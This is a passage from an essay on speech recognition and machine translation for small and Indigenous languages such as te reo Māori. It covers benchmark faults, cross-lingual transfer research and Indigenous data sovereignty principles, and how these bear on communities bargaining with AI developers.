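These faults make the scores less accurate. When a reader says the wrong word and the recogniser transcribes it correctly, the test counts an error. OpenAI's scoring method for languages other than English ignores capitals and punctuation but keeps macrons, so a model that spells *engari* correctly is marked wrong where the test misspells it. A model can therefore score higher by writing worse Māori. Nobody has measured how many of Whisper's errors on FLEURS are due to faults in the test, but they can't explain all of its 38.5% error rate. As models improve, these faults will account for a larger share of the errors counted.

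The critics have a commercial interest, since they sell and license their own Māori speech tools. But they print the faulty sentences with corrections, so any fluent speaker can check their criticism.

### Te Taumata

Te Hiku built its own test, Te Taumata, from its radio archive and from recordings of meetings. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript. If the audio was hard to make out, the two discussed it until they agreed.

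| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

The team considers Native Sound the most important part. It has four speakers born before 1930 who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger people who learned Māori as children, people who learned it later, New Zealand English in what the paper calls "true Kiwi accents", and speech that switches between the two languages. Switching was hard to find. It occurs naturally at community gatherings, where men do most of the formal speaking, so that part has ten men and three women. Unlike FLEURS, the test has many utterances of only a word or two, such as *āe* (yes) from someone agreeing with a question, and speakers who talk over one another.

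The paper compares two versions of Whisper, Meta's MMS and two versions of Te Hiku's model on six kinds of speech. Te Hiku's model performs best, though it is by far the smallest, with 120 million parameters against 1 billion for MMS and 1.55 billion for Whisper. Its overall error rate on Te Hiku's own test data fell from 27% to 10% across versions. NVIDIA, which supplied the software framework, gives the model's accuracy as 92% on Māori and 82% on bilingual speech, or error rates of very roughly 8% and 18%.

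Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours over the same period, some of it English. On the trend OpenAI found across languages, that growth would cut a 27% error rate to about 14%. Te Hiku did better. A newer model design must have helped, and careful transcripts probably did too.

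As the model got better on native speakers, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. The team attributes this to the lack of similar speech in FLEURS. Older native speakers talk slowly, pause in the middle of a thought and use northern words and place names, while FLEURS consists of long translated sentences full of foreign names, read aloud by people who sometimes stumble. Training that improves a small model on the first kind of speech may well make it worse on the second. The errors in FLEURS would add to the effect, because a model that is better at correct Māori will differ more often from incorrect reference transcripts.

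A less flattering explanation is that the model was becoming more specialised. It also did slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and on bilingual speech, where bad translation can't be the cause. The team accepted this in exchange for better results on native speakers, which its community had asked for, so whether the model counted as better depended on who chose the test.

Te Taumata is better evidence that Te Hiku's model leads than of how large its lead is. Te Hiku designed the test and keeps it private to protect the language community's control. Even without bias on anyone's part, the test favours Te Hiku's model because it comes largely from the archive that supplied the training data, follows the same transcription rules and leans towards the far north's dialect, as the paper acknowledges. For an outside company's model, both the voices and the spelling conventions are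 unfamiliar. One advantage of keeping the test private is that crawlers can't collect the answers and add them to the next model's training data. Researchers who work on Māori speech recognition can contact Te Hiku to collaborate, but outsiders can't reproduce the ranking.

### Machine translation in Wikipedia and web crawls

FLEURS at least had human translators, but much of the newer text in small languages is machine-translated, because free software lets anyone produce an article in a language they can't read.

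Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it, and that a growing share of the new text came from machine translation. He eventually asked for the site to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025. Wikipedia depends on readers who notice mistakes and fix them, and a language with tens of thousands of speakers may have only one or two people willing to do this.

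Such text spreads because developers treat Wikipedia as a trustworthy source. A translation program trained on very little Greenlandic produces a bad Wikipedia article. A crawler collects the article and labels it Greenlandic because the words look right. The next translation program learns from the article, and that program's output also goes online.

The usual cleaning steps don't remove bad machine translations. Removing duplicates misses them because each one is new text. Quality filters compare a page with examples of what is assumed to be good writing in the language, so if those examples came from the same Wikipedia as the bad translations, the filters accept nonsense. Machine-made pages can outnumber human-written ones in Greenlandic, while English has so much human text that some machine-made pages hardly matter.

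A fluent speaker would spot the problem in minutes, but the developer would first have to find one and pay for the time.

### How well recent models do

Judging by FLEURS, newer commercial systems have improved a good deal on Māori. ElevenLabs publishes its own comparison in *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*. I show it below with OpenAI's figures for the original model and large-v2, all for the Māori part of FLEURS.

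| System | Error rate on Māori FLEURS |
|---|---|
| Whisper large (2022) | 45.7% |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 42.3% |
| Whisper large-v2 (2022) | 38.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 (2023) | 36.5% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 15.6% |

The vendor's table needs some caution because it ranks the vendor first and conflicts with the 3.1% error rate on FLEURS advertised at the top of the same page. Even 15.6% would be a large improvement on 36.5%, but it can't be compared with Te Hiku's 10%, which was measured on a different and probably harder kind of speech. A company could settle the matter by asking Te Hiku to run its system on Te Taumata.

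Many larger languages are worse off. *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (Diallo, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models, from systems trained specially for Bambara to large commercial ones, on a language that millions of people in Mali speak. The test was an hour of Mali's constitution, professionally recorded without background noise or interruptions. The best word error rate was 46.76%, and ordinary conversation would presumably be harder. Newer models may do better than these February 2026 results, but a system that gets nearly half the words wrong in a studio recording is far from usable in a noisy place such as a market.

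### Does bad public data make clean data worth more?

Mislabelled recordings and machine-written pages add to a developer's data totals but do little to improve its product. The product is therefore worth less without the community's data than those totals suggest, which makes D higher.

Clean data can also do things that a larger amount of doubtful data can't. A few thousand sentences checked by speakers can train software to recognise the language, and that software can then pick out the usable part of a crawl. Old recordings have the further advantage that they can't be machine-generated. Te Hiku's platform holds about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century.

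Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which a small amount of the right data mattered. In Te Hiku's region, people often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. A new version of the model had a better overall error rate but no longer handled this pronunciation correctly. It transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as *haka mua*, which means nothing. The team suspected that the cause was 930 extra hours of English, in which an *h* sound nearly always goes with a written *h*. They fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of community recordings from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English speech. Because the team added both at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the 90 hours alone. Language specialists caught the fault, which didn't show in the overall error rate, and a developer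 without them would have shipped the model.

The developer has to know all this before it will pay for it. In the earlier example, the product was worth 4 without the community's data and D was 6. If a test that overstates quality and a large number of hours of data convince the developer that its product is already worth 8, it will make its offer as though D were 2. In that case, bad public data makes the community's data more valuable, but the developer doesn't realize it.

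A community can correct this with a private test like Te Taumata. The community can run the developer's system on recordings the developer never receives, then send back the score and some of the worst mistakes.

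## Cross-lingual transfer and how much community data it replaces

A developer that has seen its system's worst mistakes can pay speakers for more data, or it can rely on cross-lingual transfer and hope that what its model learned from other languages will fill the gap. A model trained on Icelandic has a head start on Faroese, much as someone who reads Icelandic can puzzle out a Faroese newspaper. The more transfer helps, the lower D, the marginal value of the community's own data. But transfer helps a community that trains its own model too, so it can strengthen either side's bargaining position.

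### How a model learns a small language from large ones

Before training a text model, developers use software to split words into subword units, strings of letters that recur often in the training text. Icelandic and Faroese have similar alphabets and share many words, such as *hestur* (horse) and *dagur* (day). The two languages therefore share many subword units, and a model trained on Icelandic already has useful parameters for much of the Faroese text it processes.

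The model turns each unit into a long list of numbers, which successive layers adjust to fit the context. The same parameters handle every language, and one shared pattern takes up less room than a separate one for each, so training tends to produce similar lists for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) attributes the transfer of knowledge between languages to these language-agnostic representations. For example, a model that has learned from English text that Copenhagen is a capital does not have to learn it again from Faroese text.

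The model still has to connect Faroese words to those shared patterns. Most of that connection already exists for words that look Icelandic. The model needs Faroese text to connect the other words, but much less than it would need to learn the grammar, vocabulary and facts from scratch.

Speech works in much the same way. Training on untranscribed audio teaches a model to tell speech sounds apart, and languages use overlapping sets of sounds. Transcribed recordings then link the sounds to letters. In *Omnilingual ASR*, a report from Meta, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) give an example that isolates this last step. They trained a speech recogniser without German, then tested it on the phrase *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next"). It wrote *vas comt als nekstes*, which records the sounds fairly well but misspells the words. A version that received a few transcribed German examples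 along with the audio wrote *was komt als nächstes*, with one letter missing.

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) fine-tuned 24 speech models on 50 low-resource languages, using at most 1,000 short clips of each and 82 hours in all. The best model reached a character error rate of 9.5%, a measure that counts wrong, missing and added letters rather than words. Zolkepli also trained the same designs on the same clips starting from random weights, and their error rates were at least 60 percentage points higher. So 82 hours could not have built these recognisers without what the models had already learned from larger languages.

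### Languages compete for the same parameters

All the languages a model covers share a fixed number of parameters. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) summarises a pattern that Conneau and colleagues described in 2020, known as the curse of multilinguality. Adding languages at first helps the small ones through transfer, but eventually makes the model worse at each language.

Performance can start to decline once a model covers more than a few languages. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies models that turn non-standard spellings into standard ones. On average, a language did best when its model covered two or three languages. With twelve, performance was about 40% lower, even though the total training data grew as languages were added. When the total was capped, performance fell by about 52%.

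The curse may be avoidable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the room a model needs for well-organised representations has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 40 languages to 1,600 would roughly double it. The paper also finds that real models still get worse as languages are added, by an amount that depends on the data, the computing power and the test. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* cites an argument by Foroutan and colleagues that the damage comes from noisy text in small languages rather than from the number of languages. That agrees with *UberWeb*, and it would mean that adding clean text from speakers does little harm to a model's performance in other languages.

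Fine-tuning a model on new languages makes it worse at the ones it already handled. In Zolkepli's experiments, the typical model's character error rate on English, Spanish, French and German rose by 5.7 points after fine-tuning on the 50 small languages. No company would ship that model, but it could instead freeze the original and train a small add-on called an adapter. Adapters equal to 4% of a model's parameters came within 1.1 points of the results from retraining the whole model, and on two of the three models tested they did less damage to the large languages. Competition between languages for a model's parameters is therefore a fairly weak reason to turn a small language down.

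### An early formula for transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, proposed measuring transfer in units of data. They took a model pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned it on programs in the language Python. Then they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the pretraining. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and when Python was scarce it followed a simple rule:

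D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python, D_F is the number of characters used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters in the model. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the experiments. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A smaller α means the two kinds of data are more similar.

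For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, (300,000)^0.18 is about 9.7 and (40,000,000)^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. By this estimate, pretraining multiplies the available data by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiplier of about 1,000 from their graph for the same case, so the formula is accurate only to within a factor of about two here.

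They also pretrained models on half text and half code in other programming languages, which is closer to Python than text is. For these models, the fit gave a k of 210,000 and an α of 0.096. The table applies both fits to the 40-million-parameter model. The formula doesn't work with zero Python data, so the table uses one character instead, as the paper suggests.

| Python supplied for fine-tuning | D_T after pretraining on text | D_T after pretraining on text and other code |
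|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 15 million | 163 million |
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 546 million |
| 600,000 characters | 161 million | 583 million |

After pretraining on text alone, the first 300,000 characters of target-language data raise the effective data almost tenfold, and the next 300,000 add only 13%. When the pretraining data also includes close relatives of the target language, the model starts much further ahead, the first batch roughly triples the total, and the second adds 7%. If human languages behave like this, a community's first small corpus is worth a lot and its second much less, and both are worth less to a developer that already has data in a closely related language.

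The formula also implies that a model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much effective data from the same fine-tuning set. A developer's outside option therefore improves each time it builds a bigger model, even if it finds no more text in the language, and this weakens the position of a community that plans to hold out.

All of this rests on one target, Python, which nobody speaks. The exact numbers should not go into a negotiation about Faroese.

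### Which languages help which

The largest study of the same question for human languages is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on more than 400 languages and tested on 48. Their version of effective data adds up three sources:

effective data = text in the language itself + τ₁ × text in helper 1 + τ₂ × text in helper 2 + … + τ_other × all remaining text

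Each τ (tau) converts a helper language's tokens into an equivalent number of target-language tokens. If a helper's τ were 0.1, ten of its tokens would count as one token in the target language. The formula also discounts repeated text, which matters for small languages because developers tend to train on the same few pages many times.

To find out which languages help which, they trained models on two languages in equal parts. They counted how many tokens each model needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone. If the model needs twice as many tokens, half of them in the target language, the second language has made no difference and the pair scores 0. If it needs one and a half times as many, the pair scores 0.5. A negative score means that the second language slowed learning of the target language. They measured 80 pairs directly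 and estimated scores for the other pairs among 38 languages from other training results.

Related pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and, surprisingly, Hebrew (11). Sharing a script mattered more than sharing a language family, which fits the idea that shared subword units account for much of the transfer. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, so partners were a hindrance on average in both groups. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

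Training data in one language can help a model with a second language even if data in the second doesn't help with the first. Across all language pairs, the correlation between the two directions was near zero (−0.11), although related languages that share a script, such as French and Spanish, tended to help each other about equally.

These scores probably understate how much transfer helps a language with as little text as Welsh, since in the Python experiments pretraining helped most when data was scarcest. The study's most useful result for bargaining is its estimate of what it takes to offset the curse of multilinguality. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is about 32% less text per language, so the developer still has to obtain about two thirds of the text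 for each.

*ShapleyLaw* (2026) objects that the exchange rates in *ATLAS* are ad hoc, and instead credits each language with its Shapley value. In game theory, this is the amount a player adds on joining a team, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined. Economists use Shapley values to divide the proceeds of joint work, so the method might one day help communities argue for a share. For now, it is meant to help developers choose how much of each language to train on.

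### Adding 1,700 languages at the end of training

A developer can also save a small language's text until late in training, when it helps most. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a model that processes and classifies text but does not generate it. They started with 60 languages, expanded to 110 after 2.3 trillion tokens, and added another 1,723 only for the last 100 billion tokens. By then the model had already learned representations shared across languages, so it needed few passes over the small languages' text.

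The resulting model was tested on Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and on Faroese. It had to find answers to questions in a passage after training on the task only in English. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. Adding the late languages raised the Tigrinya score by 12.1 points, from roughly 18 to 30. The Faroese score rose by 15.4 points, from roughly 59 to 75, and the finished model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger system, by 6 points.

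The model already scored about 59 in Faroese before it had trained on any text labelled as Faroese, most likely because it had learned Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages. All the text came from public collections, so no Faroese speaker had to agree to its use.

### What ten examples or ten hours of speech can do

Omnilingual ASR, the system that Keren and colleagues describe, transcribes more than 1,600 languages. Meta pretrained it on 4.3 million hours of mostly untranscribed speech. One version can also attempt a language it was never trained on if the user supplies a few transcribed examples with the recording. To train that ability, the team gave the model several transcribed recordings in one language and had it transcribe another, repeating this in hundreds of languages.

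Several experiments compare results with and without a small amount of data in the target language. The recordings differ from row to row, so only the change within each row means much.

| Languages tested | Data added in each language | Character error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 that Meta left out of training | 10 transcribed examples | 26.3% | 14.4% |
| Zolkepli's 50, with the model Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 25 clips | 60.9% | 39.3% |
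| Languages new to Meta's collection | about 10 hours on average | 47.0% | 22.6% |
| 13 for which Meta already had data | new recordings of natural speech | 39.5% | 11.5% |

Only twenty-five clips, about three minutes of audio, produced a drop of more than 20 points. The last row is more encouraging for communities, because Meta already had transcribed speech in those 13 languages, much of it probably clean recordings of people reading aloud, and new recordings of people talking naturally still removed about 70% of the errors.

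Character error rates make a system look more accurate than word error rates do, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Zolkepli's best model got 9.5% of characters wrong but 34.4% of words. *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025), which covers Manx and Cornish, reports a word error rate under 50% from 40 minutes of short recordings. A transcript with that many errors can make an archive searchable but is too inaccurate to publish.

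The same few hours of transcribed speech produce much better results in some languages than in others. In Meta's system, 95% of the languages with over 50 hours had a character error rate below 10%, compared with 36% of those with under 10 hours. Keren and colleagues also tuned small models to single languages. The error rate fell to about 2% with 9.1 hours of Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, but stayed near 30% with 7.6 hours of Eloyi, spoken in Nigeria. Upper Sorbian must benefit from being related to Polish and Czech, though its recordings may also have been easier to transcribe.

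According to *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, it is still disputed whether related languages reliably help in speech. Similar sounds may be enough for transfer, even between unrelated languages. In *WARDEN*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) worked with six hours of annotated recordings of Wardaman, an endangered language of northern Australia. They used the model's setting for Sundanese, an unrelated Indonesian language with similar sounds, as the starting point for Wardaman. They also gave a language model a dictionary compiled from experts' notes to help it translate the transcripts into English. The system beat larger open and commercial models.

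### Translating from one grammar book

Linguists have written both a dictionary and a grammar for more than half of the world's languages. If a model could learn a language from these books, a developer might not need speakers at all. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues devised a test of this, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). It uses Kalamang, a language from Indonesian New Guinea that has almost no presence on the web. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the model gets a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. With this material in the prompt, models that had never trained on Kalamang produced recognisable translations.

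*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the book helped with translation. It separated the book's translated examples from its grammar explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure overlap with a correct translation.

| Material supplied | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
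|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The book's example sentences make up less than a fifth of its text and account for nearly all of the improvement. For translation into Kalamang, providing the whole book seems to score 3.6 points higher than providing only the examples, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the examples included word-by-word glosses. A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentences did about as well as Gemini with the whole book. Later models may get more out of the explanations, since the Gemini model tested was far weaker than those of 2026.

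The result both weakens and strengthens a community's bargaining position. A published grammar already makes public the part that matters most, often over a thousand translated sentences that a linguist collected long before anyone thought of training a model on them. But 400 new sentence pairs added about 9 points in one translation direction and 12 in the other, more than the book's 80,000 words of explanation did. A few speakers could translate that many short sentences in a week or two.

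### Machine-translated and synthetic text

Text machine-translated from English can also substitute for a community's own text. For *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated 100 billion tokens of good English web pages into 36 languages. The published dataset has about 4.8 trillion tokens, with 153 times as much Irish and 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0.

This text is labelled and was translated by a known system from good source material, unlike the anonymous machine translations that spoiled the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Idahl and colleagues trained models on the translations and compared them with models trained on the same amount of native text from an earlier version of HPLT. The models trained on translations needed 72% fewer tokens to reach the same average score. Part of the advantage may come from the English pages, which the researchers had selected for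 quality. The comparison covered Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, none of which is short of text, so the result may not hold for Maltese.

Models trained on native Norwegian text did better than those trained on translated text on Norwegian idioms and local knowledge, in both written forms of the language. The usual multiple-choice tests did not distinguish good translation systems from poor ones, although a test of fluency did. A developer that looks only at the usual scores could conclude that it doesn't need native writing, and would notice the difference only after its users did.

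Synthetic data also needs real data to start from. Dhawan and Grant (2026), in *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*, improved translation between Spanish and both Guarani and Quechua by adding sentence pairs generated by a system that could already translate those languages. Their general-purpose text cleaning worked less well for Aymara, which builds very long words. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) starts from grammar books for Kalamang, Mandan and a Romansh dialect, but its method still uses about 800 authentic sentences per language as seeds, which someone had to collect from a speaker.

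### What other languages can't supply

Transfer works best for what languages share, so it leaves gaps in what is particular to a language or place. Dialect is the clearest example. More data from a widely spoken language can even do harm, as extra English apparently did to Te Hiku's handling of the northern *wh*.

Writing a language is harder than reading it, because a writer has to know words that a reader could guess from context. *Omnilingual MT* (Costa-jussà and Dale, 2026), Meta's report on a translation system for 1,600 languages, found that existing models could often interpret a poorly supported language but frequently failed to produce it with any fidelity. Meta's system increases the number of languages in which coherent output is possible.

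Isolates, languages with no known relatives, would be expected to gain least from transfer, but there is little evidence either way. Keren and colleagues group isolates with other languages of similar structure, so their averages don't show how isolates did. Results in *ATLAS* and from the Wardaman system suggest that script and sound can help without any family connection, so an isolate written in the Latin alphabet, such as Basque, can still benefit from transfer.

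Transfer worsens the shortage of test data, because it lets developers add languages faster than anyone can check them. Marone and colleagues found good, widely used tests for only two of the 1,723 languages added to mmBERT at the end of training. Aycock and colleagues left out human evaluation because they had no practical way to engage proficient Kalamang speakers. Marivate argues that the early enthusiasm for transfer rested on an unexamined assumption that it could replace long-term human work on each language. This criticism holds at least for judging quality, and a private test such as Te Taumata keeps its value however good transfer gets.

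### Does transfer make a community dispensable?

With cross-lingual transfer, a developer needs only around ten hours of speech for a usable start in a new language, and ten people can supply that. Meta planned to record ten native speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages, recruiting and paying them through local organisations. Speakers chose what to talk about from a list of more than 1,500 questions. The plan needed no radio archive and no agreement with a body that represents the whole language. Meta has published the recordings, 3,350 hours in 348 languages, so every other developer can get them too.

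Cross-lingual transfer makes the first hours of data in a language especially valuable, but the payment goes to whoever records them. A community that wants to bargain over those hours therefore has to act before someone else records them, which weakens the argument that transfer strengthens communities.

The shortcut doesn't always work. Meta could not find suitable speakers for every language in time. When a second supplier checked samples from 206 languages, it found wrong language labels in 20 of them. Among transcripts with serious faults, the most common fault was text that didn't match the audio. Bypassing a community of forty elderly speakers who all know one another is much harder than bypassing one of 5 million, although a product in the smaller language will also earn much less.

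How far transfer replaces a community depends mostly on what it has to offer:

| Material | Can transfer replace it? |
|---|---|
| General text for search or classification, where the language has a large relative | Mostly |
| Careful readings of standard text | Largely, once a few hours exist |
| The first ten hours of natural speech | No, but many speakers can supply them |
| Further hours of ordinary conversation | Partly, with shrinking returns |
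| Translated sentence pairs | No, and a few hundred make a difference |
| Dialect, idiom, old recordings | Hardly at all |
| Test sets and expert judgement | No |

Developers may be able to do without data from Faroese and Upper Sorbian speakers, because both languages have large, well-documented relatives in the same script. Icelandic has such relatives too, but it also has the support of a state. Te reo Māori is harder to replace because its close relatives, such as Hawaiian and Tahitian, are low-resource themselves, and much the same is true of Dholuo. Collecting data from many small languages at once may not make up for the lack of a large relative. Zolkepli trained a model on forty small languages and then on ten more, and it learned the ten no faster than a model that had skipped the forty. The forty were not chosen as relatives of the ten, so a set of Polynesian languages might do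 better, but this evidence suggests that one small community's data is a poor replacement for another's.

The better argument for communities is that transfer lets them build their own tools with little data and computing time. Keren and colleagues needed one hour on 32 graphics processors to tune their smallest recogniser to a single language. In six of the eleven languages they tried, all with under ten hours of training data, the tuned recogniser beat Meta's largest general system, which is more than twenty times its size. In the bargaining model, this is the case where transfer helps both sides, and a community with its own tool can manage without a deal.

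That independence still depends on a model built by someone else. Longpre and colleagues found that starting from an existing multilingual model works better than training from scratch with fewer than about 144 billion tokens, which is far more text than small languages have. Nearly every small language community is therefore better off building on a large developer's model, as long as the developer keeps releasing it on terms that allow this. A community that objects to how the developer got its data, as Te Hiku did with Whisper, has to give up this advantage.

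## Indigenous data sovereignty and who may speak for a language

Te Hiku turned down a better version of Whisper because it objected to how OpenAI had obtained the recordings. That objection makes sense only if a people has a claim on its language beyond the copyright in any one recording. The movement for Indigenous data sovereignty, which grew out of disputes over medical research rather than language, makes that claim.

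### From health surveys to speech models

In the 1990s, scientists in Arizona took blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe to study diabetes, then used it for other research the donors had not agreed to. In *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the First Nations Information Governance Centre cites this case among the reasons for the OCAP principles, which the steering committee of a Canadian health survey drew up in 1998.

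OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It controls every stage of research about itself, can access data about itself no matter who holds it, and decides who else can access that data. Possession means physical control of the data. The committee added it soon after the other three, and the Centre calls it the mechanism that protects ownership. A developer that followed OCAP would probably have to train on machines the Nation controls, and could not take the archive away.

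The Centre trademarked the name after finding that researchers were misrepresenting the principles. It insists that they belong to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general, and that each Nation may interpret them in its own way. A developer that satisfies one Cree-speaking Nation therefore still has to negotiate separately with any other whose data it wants to use.

*Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), published by the Māori data sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, defines Māori data as any digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, their language, culture, resources or environments. Data usually falls under the law of the country where it is stored. Te Mana Raraunga wants Māori data to come under Māori governance instead, so a recording from the far north of New Zealand would remain under that governance even on a server in Oregon.

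Māori and other Indigenous scholars then led the drafting of an international version at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018. Many scientists were already following the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Such data is very convenient for training models. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between this openness, including for machine learning, and the protection of Indigenous rights. The workshop's draft responded to that tension and became the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, and its drafters meant it to work alongside FAIR.

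Both the Māori principles and CARE require free, prior and informed consent. People must agree without pressure, before the work starts, and knowing what they are agreeing to. For a developer, the three sets of principles come to roughly this:

| | Whose agreement | Where the data stays | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCAP (1998) | The First Nation's, under its own protocols | In the Nation's physical control | Access to the data and a say at every stage |
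| Te Mana Raraunga (2018) | That of Māori, who also decide what is *tapu* (restricted) | In New Zealand whenever possible | Individual and collective benefit, a record of where the data came from, training for Māori workers |
| CARE (2019) | The people's and the individual's | No fixed rule | Equitable benefit, help with skills and infrastructure, a record of any limits on reuse |

The records are the easiest part to put into practice. The engineering body IEEE has published a standard for them, which the Native Nations Institute describes as a process for recording the provenance of data related to Indigenous Peoples. If OpenAI had kept such records for Whisper, it could have answered Te Hiku's questions about the 1,381 hours.

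All three documents are about data, and a trained model is harder to govern. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extends the Māori principles to the model itself. Māori would control its design, inputs, maintenance and deployment, and the communities it affects would have to consent separately to its development and its use. In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council, which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, went further in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, written with the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine. The paper calls for community collaborators to own both data and models "entirely" and to keep the right to consent throughout a project.

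A community can fully own a speech recogniser tuned to its language. That can't work for a system like Meta's, which uses the same parameters for 1,600 languages, because nobody can say which parameters belong to Kwak'wala. The developer could leave the language out, or put what is specific to it in an adapter that the community owns. Continuing consent is also hard to honour in full. If someone withdraws a recording, the developer can delete it, but the only sure way to remove what the model learned from it is to retrain the model without it.

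### The argument for collective control

Ray Taken Alive teaches Lakota on the Standing Rock Reservation in North and South Dakota. A non-profit used his late grandmother, Delores Taken Alive, as a main source for its books. In the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*, he writes that her words are also "mine, my children's, my unborn grandchildren's". She had inherited the language and could teach it to anyone she liked, but on this view she could not sign it away on her own, because it belonged to others too.

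Speech in te reo Māori is scarce largely because the state suppressed the language. In the workshop that Hill reported on, Amber Craig compared data collection to the way colonists surveyed, mapped and took Māori land. Craig said the value then goes offshore and companies sell the knowledge back to the people it came from.

The movement therefore concludes that individual consent isn't enough. Kukutai points out that a technology company can make inferences about a whole group, that individual rights do little to prevent this, and that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is fundamentally about collective rights. The data externality that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled supports the same conclusion, since a speaker who consents is partly deciding for others in the community.

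These steps are not equally strong. English is also inherited and collective, and few people think its speakers must consent as a body. Lakota differs because the Lakota are a people with their own governments and a recognised right to self-determination, and because they could lose the language altogether. The argument from suppression fits some cases better than others. The United States ran boarding schools that punished children for speaking Native languages, and most of the large AI companies are American, so the connection is fairly direct for Lakota. OpenAI had no part in the suppression of te reo in New Zealand's schools, so the complaint against it rests mainly on its having taken the recordings without asking.

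Most of the recent statements are also about taking data without asking. The council and Pine describe a "smash-and-grab" approach in which developers disregard terms of use. Their example is Meta, which built text-to-speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from scraped Bible recordings, apparently against the publisher's terms, and released them without the knowledge of the people whose voices it had used. A September 2026 article in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026), which does not represent UN policy, calls for Indigenous people to join the bodies that set standards and audit systems, and for developers to establish who has "the power to say no". It adds that some knowledge should not be digitised at all.

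### Who gives the community's consent?

The council and Pine tell companies to get consent from "a community language authority" before releasing a model openly. They also suggest asking companies how they check that the speakers they work with have a mandate. The question is sensible, but they do not define the authority or explain what to do when two bodies claim to be it. The council could not fill the role because it is a public corporation that the provincial government set up in 1990.

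Carroll and colleagues give the clearest rule, which is that data sovereignty rights belong to Indigenous Peoples and their nations. Non-profits, health services and businesses may be Indigenous and have a legitimate interest, but they do not hold inherent sovereignty. By this test, Te Hiku Media has standing because tribes set it up, whereas a start-up would not gain standing just by having equally fluent staff.

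The rule leaves city dwellers dependent on a tribal government that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Kukutai notes that the vast majority of Māori record a tribal affiliation in the census, but that does not by itself give them a vote on the tribe's archive.

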